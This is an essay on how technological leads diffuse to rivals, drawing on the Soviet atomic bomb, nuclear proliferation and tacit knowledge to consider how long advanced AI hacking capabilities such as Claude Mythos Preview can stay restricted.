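# Technologies whose early controllers lost their advantage, and what they suggest about AI in cyber security

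## What a technological lead is and how its length is measured

A technological lead is a period in which one holder, or a small group, can do something that rivals cannot. The United States had such a lead in atomic weapons after 1945. Intelligence agencies have had leads in cryptography (the making and breaking of codes), and several states have had them in tools for breaking into computers. Many of these leads ended through diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to rivals and then to anyone who wants it. The time this takes varies widely, and the holder rarely knows it in advance.

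In 2026 the question arose of how long a few AI developers could keep an advanced hacking ability to themselves. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks, and limited it to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic warned in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. A month later its competitor OpenAI offered vetted defenders of critical infrastructure GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant of its own model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI expected access to broaden over time, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain,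 Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the best models could surpass prevailing security know-how within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*.

After August 1945, everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and American policymakers became obsessed with how long another country would take to get one, as Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Much policy depends on the answer to that kind of question. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the AI race, identifies a "durable lead assumption" in the American debate and asks whether a head start of even a year or two would justify giving up protective oversight. It also questions whether the lead is durable. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and still could not hold a lasting gap in capability, largely because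 efficiency gains let competitors reach the same level with far fewer resources. That argument concerns AI in general and predates Mythos Preview, so it does not settle how long a lead in hacking ability lasts.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its owner does not intend. For example, a supermarket's self-checkout till might accept a negative quantity because its programmer never considered negative numbers. A shopper who enters -1 for a television would then get its price taken off the bill. The flaw may go unnoticed for years. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. In this case, it could be a customer's written steps for getting the discount while keeping the total above zero and not setting off an alarm. Security people call the flaw, or the exploit for it, a zero-day as long as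 the maker of the till does not know about the flaw.

Eventually an accountant spots odd totals, and the maker sends out a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here it might be a single line that rejects negative numbers. The patch protects only the shops that install it. A shop that delays may be at greater risk than before, since anyone who reads the new line can see what the old version lacked.

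Software flaws can go unnoticed for decades. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reports that the maintainers have since patched both.

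When a program finds the flaws, it also matters who can get a copy of it. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has the weights can run the model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are closed models, which means that their developers keep the weights and let others use the models only through a service, which they can refuse to a customer or switch off. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them afterwards. So once an open-weight model reaches a given level of skill, everyone with enough computing power has that skill too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still well behind the best closed models at developing exploits.

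### What a follower needs

A rival who wants to catch up may lack the knowledge that the technology works at all, a design for it, the materials or machines to make it, or people with practice in making it.

Followers usually learn that a technology works when its holder first uses it in public. They then know that the effort will not be wasted, but they may know very little else. Eighteenth-century Europeans could buy and handle Chinese porcelain, but to make their own they still had to find deposits of kaolin, the right clay, and work out how to build the kilns. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, whose 1940 analysis Potts discusses in *Technological Transfer and Innovation in Ancient Eurasia* (2012), called this "stimulus diffusion". He thought the Europeans had made a real invention, but not an independent one, because they knew from the Chinese product what to aim for.

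Designs leak too, somewhat later. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) summarises earlier work by the economist Edwin Mansfield on American companies, which found that competitors learned of a firm's development efforts within 12 to 18 months and of the finished product about 12 months after that. Mansfield and two co-authors estimated that imitation cost two-thirds as much as the original innovation. A follower can also reach the design by rediscovery, which means finding the same thing without access to the first party's work.

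Reproducing a technology can require practised people, a need that is easy to overlook when the instructions are complete. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories that were trying to build a newly designed laser. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had talked to people who knew how. They had picked up tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by practice and from each other. An editorial in Nature gives riding a bicycle as the classic example and making an atomic bomb as a less familiar one. All the instructions may be on the internet, but the reader still lacks the experience of having done it. Ordinary engineers face a similar problem. According to von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, engineers who need know-how that their firm lacks typically cannot find it in publications. They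 must develop it themselves or ask other specialists, and those most likely to have it often work for a competitor.

Some technologies let a follower skip most of this list by stealing the product. A thief can run a stolen exploit, and one who takes a model's weights needs only enough machines to run the model, not the training method or the people who devised it. Porcelain is different, because a thief cannot use a stolen plate to make another.

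### Three clocks

"How long did the lead last?" has at least three sensible answers, depending on what one counts as the end. It helps to think of three clocks that all start at the holder's first success:

- The rival clock stops when a rival first succeeds at the same thing.
- The availability clock stops when more or less anyone who wants the capability can get it.
- The defence clock stops when a defence makes the capability useless.

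An invented case shows how much the three clocks can differ. In 2000 a government laboratory builds a device that opens a common model of electronic safe by listening to its motor. A foreign laboratory does the same in 2003. The safe's maker introduces a silent motor in 2006, but owners replace their safes slowly, and the last old ones remain in use until 2018. From 2012, anyone can buy the listening device online for the price of a bicycle. Measured from 2000, the rival clock reads three years, the availability clock twelve and the defence clock eighteen. Burglars therefore have six years in which they can buy the device and still find safes it opens. If owners had replaced their safes by 2010, the device would have been useless to burglars by the time they could buy it, although the first laboratory would still have lost its monopoly in 2003.

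Two figures from 2026 differ because they measure different clocks. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. That is close enough to put the rival clock at about a month, counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said on 2 June that the company expected many other AI companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after the April announcement. This forecast is closer to the availability clock, although that clock runs until anyone can have the capability, not just many companies. The one-month figure is uncertain at both ends, because Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it, and outsiders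 do not know when OpenAI's model first reached the same level.

The defence clock needs more care when the capability is skill at finding flaws. Once users install a patch, one exploit stops being useful, but the model can still find the next vulnerability. That ability stays valuable to an attacker for as long as important software contains flaws that the model can find and users have not yet patched. Anthropic wrote that by June the bottleneck for defenders had moved from finding flaws to verifying them, disclosing them to the people responsible and patching them. The speed of this clock therefore depends heavily on the habits of software maintainers and users, who may have no AI model.

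*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measures something close to the rival clock for ordinary commercial products. It covers 46 major product innovations in the United States and records the time from each product's commercial introduction to the entry of the first competitors. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986. The paper attributes the fall partly to the growth of markets but largely to the easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms. In the terms used above, designs and practised people had become easier to obtain. The 3.4-year figure should not be applied to state secrets, which are not consumer products, but the downward trend is suggestive.

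### How far behind is a follower?

The clocks time a single capability from start to finish. In a field that keeps advancing, people more often quote the relative lead, which is the number of months by which the best follower trails the leader at a given moment. A six-month lead usually does not mean that the follower would draw level in six months if the leader stopped. Gan (2026) explains why in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development.

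Gan separates the capability gap (how much better the leader is) from the calendar lag (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now, which is the relative lead) and from the catch-up time (how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead). The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount $a$ each month, and diffusion from the leader closes a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap $G$. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

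$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. Round numbers make the point easier to see. Let the gap be 60 points, and let the follower gain 10 points a month, 8 by diffusion and 2 by its own research. It is then six months behind. But when the leader stops and the gap has shrunk to 30 points, diffusion yields only 4 points a month, because there is less left to learn, and near the end the follower has little but its own 2 points. The formula gives about 12 months. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would need exactly its calendar lag, so the more a follower depends on diffusion, the more the quoted lag understates the time the leader has in hand.

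Gan's main example follows the same pattern, with a lag of six months, a catch-up time of 12 months and about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress coming from diffusion. The lag and the catch-up time are taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81 per cent is calculated from the model, so none of these figures measures a real country. The example also assumes that computing power grows, which shortens the time the follower needs. If both sides pause development while their computing power keeps growing, a follower that secretly resumes work after one year needs 8.6 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it resumes after two years, it needs 5.7 months, although the capability gap is the same.

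### What the historical record leaves out

Evidence from past cases is incomplete because a secret that never got out leaves no case to study. Suppose an agency learned to read a cipher in 1960, used the method for thirty years and burned the files when the cipher fell out of use. Historians would not know about that lead, but they could study one that ended when another agency's secret leaked after four years. The known cases therefore probably lean towards short leads, and nobody can say by how much. Leads that still hold today are also hard to measure, since only their minimum length is known.

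Even when a lead has clearly ended, the cause may be in doubt. Scholars argued for decades over whether metalworking in China began independently or owed something to contact with the west. Potts quotes the metallurgist Cyril Stanley Smith, who asked whether transmission has to leave a record and could not believe that people had come by the basic ideas of metallurgy so easily. Donald Wagner answered in 1993 that those who claim a transfer must provide positive evidence, because their opponents can never prove that none took place. Mei Jianjun later found some evidence by linking early metal objects from Xinjiang, in north-western China, to cultures of the western steppe. Leaks through spies or engineers who talk also leave few traces, so some apparent rediscoveries may have been leaks.

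Hindsight also affects which cases get studied. Historians have studied the atomic bomb closely because it turned out to matter, and Ord (2022) notes that all five major powers of the time tried to build one. A capability that five great powers want at once will probably spread faster than one that nobody else is looking for. Agarwal and Gort's 46 products may be biased in the same way, since innovations that become "major" tend to be the ones most worth copying. Cases picked this way are better evidence about how leads end than about how long they typically last.

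## How the American atomic monopoly ended in four years

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test. That gap was slightly longer than the roughly three and a half years that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, had taken to build the bomb.

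An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei in a chain reaction. It can use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest (enrichment) requires huge plants. Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a working nuclear reactor. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 in a simple "gun" design, which fires one piece of the metal into another. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium and needed implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a core from all sides at once. A country that wanted a bomb in 1945 therefore had to believe that one would work, choose between the two materials, find a design, and then obtain a great deal of uranium and the industry to process it.

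### Proof that a bomb would work

Soviet physicists had thought about atomic bombs well before Hiroshima. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction would take about 10 kilograms of material, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). They built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published after wondering whether he should. The German invasion in June stopped their work.

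That October a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD Report, a secret British study that concluded a bomb was feasible within a few years. The Soviet government did not act on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it, but it stayed small. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory.

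Two weeks after Hiroshima, on 20 August 1945, Stalin signed a decree that made building the bomb the state's highest priority. Official figures for 1951 show that more than 600,000 people were involved in the project in some way. The Soviet leadership had held a stolen report on the bomb's feasibility for almost four years, but Beria could suspect that such a report was planted. The public destruction of a city was much harder to doubt and had far more effect.

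### The outline, in print

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report was meant to inform citizens, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted it to set the limit on what his former staff could say. He threatened prosecution for anyone who said more.

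*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how Groves let the basic nuclear physics into the Smyth Report but cut the metallurgy, much of the chemistry and everything about implosion. Hanford, the site that made the plutonium, had used a fifth of the project's resources but got only two paragraphs in the report. The Smyth Report did disclose which ways of making bomb material had worked, and roughly how, which can save a follower years of work on the ones that had not.

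Historians disagree about whom the Smyth Report helped. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books in 1995, counted it among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between possible methods. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes that countries seeking a bomb found it useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. But Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* argues that the government designed the report to make a bomb harder for others to build. A report that is nearly all physics could mislead readers about where the difficulty lay, but it is unlikely to have misled Kurchatov, who already knew about implosion from his spies.

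Soviet readers also studied the text closely. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, caused by fission products, had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from running. That sentence was deleted from the next edition. The Russian translation otherwise followed the later edition, but it restored the sentence.

### The design, by theft

The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, with a British team in 1944. He sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before anyone had tested it. He also reported that plutonium nuclei often split spontaneously, which would set off a gun-type bomb too early and ruin it. Soviet scientists could not have discovered this themselves at the time because they had no plutonium to examine.

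Ted Hall, aged 19, and the machinist David Greenglass also passed on information from Los Alamos, and Groves's security force caught none of the three there. In 2019 two historians identified another spy in the project, named Seborer (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. He proposed promising lines of research in seminars and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Khariton, who headed the Soviet weapons laboratory, knew more, but he and his group still had to check everything because the description of the American design might have been unreliable or planted. Khariton later told Holloway that they copied the design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

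### The uranium, by any means available

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Gordin recounts that Groves had arranged for an Anglo-American trust to buy up 97 per cent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the ore available to the Americans could contain 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet plants often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2 per cent.

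Some of the Soviet project's first uranium came from Germany. Khariton and a colleague went there in May 1945 and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. American troops had meanwhile removed another 1,000 tons from territory that was about to pass to Soviet control. Larger deposits turned up in 1946 in the Erzgebirge, the mountains between the Soviet zone of Germany and Czechoslovakia, and about 200,000 people eventually mined uranium for the project in Eastern Europe. Prospectors also found ore in Central Asia, where prisoners dug much of it. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the Central Asian search back to a radium mine discovered at the end of the nineteenth century, so the Soviet Union had some experience to draw on.

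The experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the first production reactor, near Chelyabinsk, in June 1948. Holloway said in his interview that problems then closed the production reactor for a year, but the stoppage may have been shorter, because the test came only 14 months after the reactor started. Either way, the project missed Kurchatov's original target of a bomb in 1947 by about two years.

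### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet Union lie between one and three years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the 1949 test, says that spying saved a year or two, and the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the time saved is hard to quantify because the Soviets redid all the work independently. He adds that most of the labour in making a nuclear weapon goes into producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, and that Soviet engineers had to work out most of that for themselves.

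A bomb needs both a design and a core, so a stolen design saves no time if the plutonium for the core would have taken longer than an independent design. Plutonium seems to have been the slower of the two. The Americans started their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb about 31 months later. The Soviets took about 32 months from their first reactor to their test, although they already had a description of the bomb when they built the reactor. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the Manhattan Project physicist Harold Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, agreed that the Soviet difficulty was production and not science.

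The stolen design still mattered. Without Fuchs, the Soviets might have discovered the problem with plutonium only when their production reactor started in June 1948. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, said his laboratory gave implosion top priority in late 1943, about 20 months before the first test. At the same speed, the Soviet bomb would have come in early 1950, half a year later than it did. A less experienced team could easily have taken longer, but the delay had a limit, because the Soviets could have built a gun-type bomb, which uses enriched uranium and needs no implosion. They first obtained highly enriched uranium in 1951. The theft of the design therefore probably saved between half a year and two or three years, which is consistent with Holloway's estimate of 1951 or 1952. This rough estimate assumes that the Soviet reactors and enrichment plants would have been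 ready at the same time without espionage, though spies had supplied some information about those as well.

The hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion, gives some indication of what Soviet physicists could do with little help. Fuchs had reported on early American ideas for it, but these turned out to be misleading. Andrei Sakharov, Zeldovich and their colleagues apparently found the design that worked on their own. The United States tested such a bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed three years later, in November 1955. By then the Soviet Union already had reactors, mines and a weapons laboratory, so the comparison with the 1949 atomic bomb is loose. Still, the short lag makes it hard to believe that the Soviet Union would have waited ten or twenty years for an atomic bomb if Fuchs had stayed silent.

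### Why most forecasts were too long

Many Americans did expect it to take that long. The forecasts below come from Gordin, Steury and Burr, with spans of years converted into dates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
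| General Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the work was completely secret |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
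| CIA | 20 September 1949 | Mid-1953 |

Three weeks after the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb, the CIA repeated, for the last time, its standing forecast of when the country would have one. An American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific on 3 September, and scientists were already analysing it, but the CIA office that wrote the forecast was cut off from this work. President Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days after the forecast was issued.

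Groves had the best information of anyone, but his forecasts were among the worst. The shortage of uranium and the ruined state of Soviet industry slowed the Soviet project, much as he expected. He did not foresee that Stalin would force an impoverished country to pay whatever it cost. Groves also knew a secret that most outside forecasters did not, which was that his side controlled nearly all known uranium. Knowing this made his forecast worse, because few people had had reason to look for uranium before the war, and there turned out to be plenty more. The physicists who predicted five or six years knew their Soviet colleagues and rated them highly. Gordin thinks they came closer partly by luck, since they had paid less attention to the industrial problems that caused the delays.

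The CIA made a similar mistake about uranium, despite having better evidence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in extracting uranium metal, and the quantity implied an output of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Shipping documents and wartime aerial photographs supported the report. The analysts set it aside because pre-war geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore.

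In June 1947 the same analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor. They added the time the Americans had needed to get from that stage to a bomb, which gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date. Steury criticises this reliance on American experience, but the method worked surprisingly well. If the analysts had known that the reactor started in December 1946, the same calculation would have given July 1949, one month before the actual test. Such a close match is partly luck, but the estimate went wrong mainly because the agency considered its worst case a remote possibility and settled on 1953.

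The agency also had a true report that it seems to have misread. Its July 1948 memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentions that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. Stalin had reason to be disturbed, because his project was going to miss its 1947 target, but it was still years ahead of the schedule the CIA had estimated.

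Neither Groves nor the CIA accounted for espionage, and the CIA still believed in 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from it. Many forecasters were also vague about whether they meant a first test, a working factory or a stockpile. Gordin observes that estimates tended to stay at "five years" as time passed, so the predicted date could slip without forecasters noticing.

### The Nth Country Experiment

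By the early 1960s, American analysts worried about the "Nth country", the next state to build a bomb. In spring 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tried to find out how much such a country could do with public information alone. It hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

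According to the National Security Archive (2025), the team could use published literature and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all classified information. It communicated with its supervisors only in writing, so that their reactions could not give anything away. The imaginary country would pay for only one bomb material. The physicists chose plutonium and implosion because they found implosion more interesting and thought it had more potential, although they acknowledged that a uranium gun would have been much quicker to design. The laboratory had expected the experiment to last a year. It ended in April 1967, after three years and about three person-years of work, with a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make.

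Nobody built the team's bomb, so the only evidence that it would have worked is other people's opinions. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, told the team that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, is sceptical. He points out that the laboratory's own calculations, which used computer programs the team did not have, differed from some of the team's numbers, and that two reviewers thought the team was too confident about the yield. He suspects the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, while the organisers had in mind a dozen or so. Documents released since then somewhat strengthen the case that the bomb would have worked, because in them Frank describes the experiment as a success. However, Frank helped run the experiment, and censors have removed the passages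 that might settle the question.

Even if the design was good, the experiment tested only a small part of what a country has to do to build a bomb. The team did not have to find uranium, run a reactor or cast explosives. The report estimated that 50 kilograms of plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing around $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos in 1943, the participants knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of later publications to read. Frank also put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The experiment therefore suggests only that, by the mid-1960s, secrecy about the design was a weak barrier, at least for a state that could afford the plutonium.

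### What the monopoly bought

The United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, according to Carnegie Quarterly, and Stalin knew from Fuchs that the number was small. He thought war was unlikely soon but expected the Americans to use the bomb as leverage in negotiations over Europe, and he decided that the best defence was to look unimpressed. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Soviet diplomats took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe. The American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, hoped to turn the monopoly into political pressure, but Washington never worked out a clear strategy for doing so.

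The United States made its main attempt to trade its lead for a lasting agreement in June 1946, when its delegate Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and controls set up later, and the two sides never reached an agreement.

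The veto was an obvious obstacle, but Peierls, following Holloway, thought that Stalin would have rejected the plan even without that clause. Stalin suspected a scheme to make the American monopoly permanent. He had some grounds for this, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would know how to make them whatever happened afterwards. Washington had little reason to disarm first and trust a secretive dictatorship to follow. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had hoped that telling Stalin about the bomb before its use would build enough trust for an agreement. Holloway shared that view when he began his research, but came to believe that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. He still thinks that frankness in 1945 might have made relations less hostile.

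The Berlin crisis is the hardest case to interpret. In June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to the western sectors of the city. The monopoly did not prevent this direct challenge, but Stalin kept it short of war. He let Western aircraft supply the city and lifted the blockade in May 1949. Korea may also be evidence that the bomb deterred him. Burr writes that having a bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South, which suggests that the American monopoly had held him back before. But Communists also won the civil war in China in autumn 1949, and that alone could have made him bolder in Asia.

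The opposing view is that there was little to deter. Holloway found no Soviet plan for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe in any document he saw, and CIA analysts at the time also thought an attack unlikely. The Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war and was still recovering, which was a strong reason for caution with or without an American bomb. On balance, the monopoly may have limited how far Stalin would go in a crisis, but it is hard to name a concession he made because of it.

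A few people in the West wanted to go further and attack the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. They assumed that the American advantage could only shrink once the Soviet Union had a bomb, so a war that was coming anyway would be better fought early. Preventive war never became policy, and the assumption behind it was wrong. A later study at the Russian weapons laboratory, which Holloway described to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, concluded that even the roughly 1,000 American bombs of 1953 could not have won a war against the Soviet Union, let alone the 56 of 1948. By 1957 the United States had about 5,000, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. The Soviet stockpile was about a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s. American superiority was therefore far greater eight years after the monopoly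 ended than at any time during it, although by then a war would have brought nuclear retaliation.

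## Why some leads lasted: materials, skill and organisation

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after four years, but the weapons then spread slowly, and they are still not widely available more than eighty years after the first bomb. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts nine. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the first five, while South Africa built a few bombs and gave them up.

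### Material, controls and choice

Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core, limits who can build a bomb, much as computing power limits who can train the largest AI models. Its production is also hard to hide. Allison and Herzog point out that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, where outsiders will probably not notice, but that making the material produces detectable emissions or takes large installations. This gives rivals time to interfere. In 1981 Israeli aircraft wrecked the Osirak reactor, which Iraq may have planned to use to make plutonium for a bomb, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear facilities in Iran.

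Governments have also tried to keep the equipment from other countries. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent chemists to West Germany to study gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and then tried to buy some. According to documents that Burr introduces, American occupation authorities refused, although the machines were so weak that Brazil would have needed many years to make enough material for one bomb.

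Nearly every country also belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Members other than the five early nuclear powers promise not to acquire a bomb and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear sites. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, counts only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, most of which gave it up well short of a bomb. Jenkins thinks members keep to the treaty mainly because they don't want an arms race with their neighbours. But the inspectors largely missed a big Iraqi programme that came to light in 1991, and North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

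Many other countries could have built a bomb and decided not to. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries. Since only nine states have nuclear weapons today, at least eleven of the twenty do not, including Italy and Sweden. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp suggested that most such states were satisfied with being able to build a weapon if they needed one, and valued their economic and security ties with countries like the United States more than the weapon itself.

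Kennedy's figure was then not far off as a count of the countries that could build a bomb, but he overestimated how many would choose to. Groves had made the opposite mistake in the 1940s, when he underestimated how badly Stalin wanted one. Choice probably explains most of the gap between nine countries and 25, while scarce material and supplier controls explain why a few determined governments, such as those of Iraq and Libya, failed or ran out of time. These causes are hard to separate fully, because a government's choice depends on how difficult and expensive a bomb is to build. If it took a month and a small workshop, more countries would presumably want one, and each would have less reason to trust its neighbours not to build one.

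### What the drawings leave out

In a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons are hard to build partly because designing them takes tacit knowledge as well as material. They also argued that countries could partly lose the ability to design these weapons if they stopped practising it.

Some of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Eugene Wigner told his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be easy once the plutonium existed. The first plan for the laboratory included six theoretical physicists, twelve experimental ones, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was engineering, such as casting high explosive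 without cracks or bubbles.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said the programs still left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One interviewee had tried and failed to write down all the designers' knowledge in a classified textbook. The factories relied on similar skills. In one bonding process, workers judged by eye when a metal surface was clean enough, because no instrument could do it as well.

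The third body of evidence is the experience of countries that came later. MacKenzie and Spinardi give these dates for the programmes that led to a test:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 |

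Britain should have found the atomic bomb easiest to build, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory for copying the Nagasaki bomb. They knew what the parts should look like but often did not know how to make them. Nobody could stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly as they set, so the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master implosion.

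Iraq tried to solve the problem by buying vacuum furnaces, a press for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs, mostly from Western companies. After about fifteen years it still had no settled design. An inspector said he would not want to be nearby if the weapon it was designing in 1991 fell off a desk, because it would have been so close to going off by itself.

Skill that people pass on in person can be lost when they retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that after perhaps two generations without design or production, a country would have to reinvent much of the bomb even if it had kept the documents. They found a mild case in the American pause in testing that began in 1958. Designers came to trust their computer programs more as experienced colleagues left, and a later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. A clearer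 example came to light later, in 2009, when the American Government Accountability Office reported that the country's nuclear weapons agency had forgotten how to make a warhead material known as Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had left. It eventually made the material again, after delays and at considerable expense.

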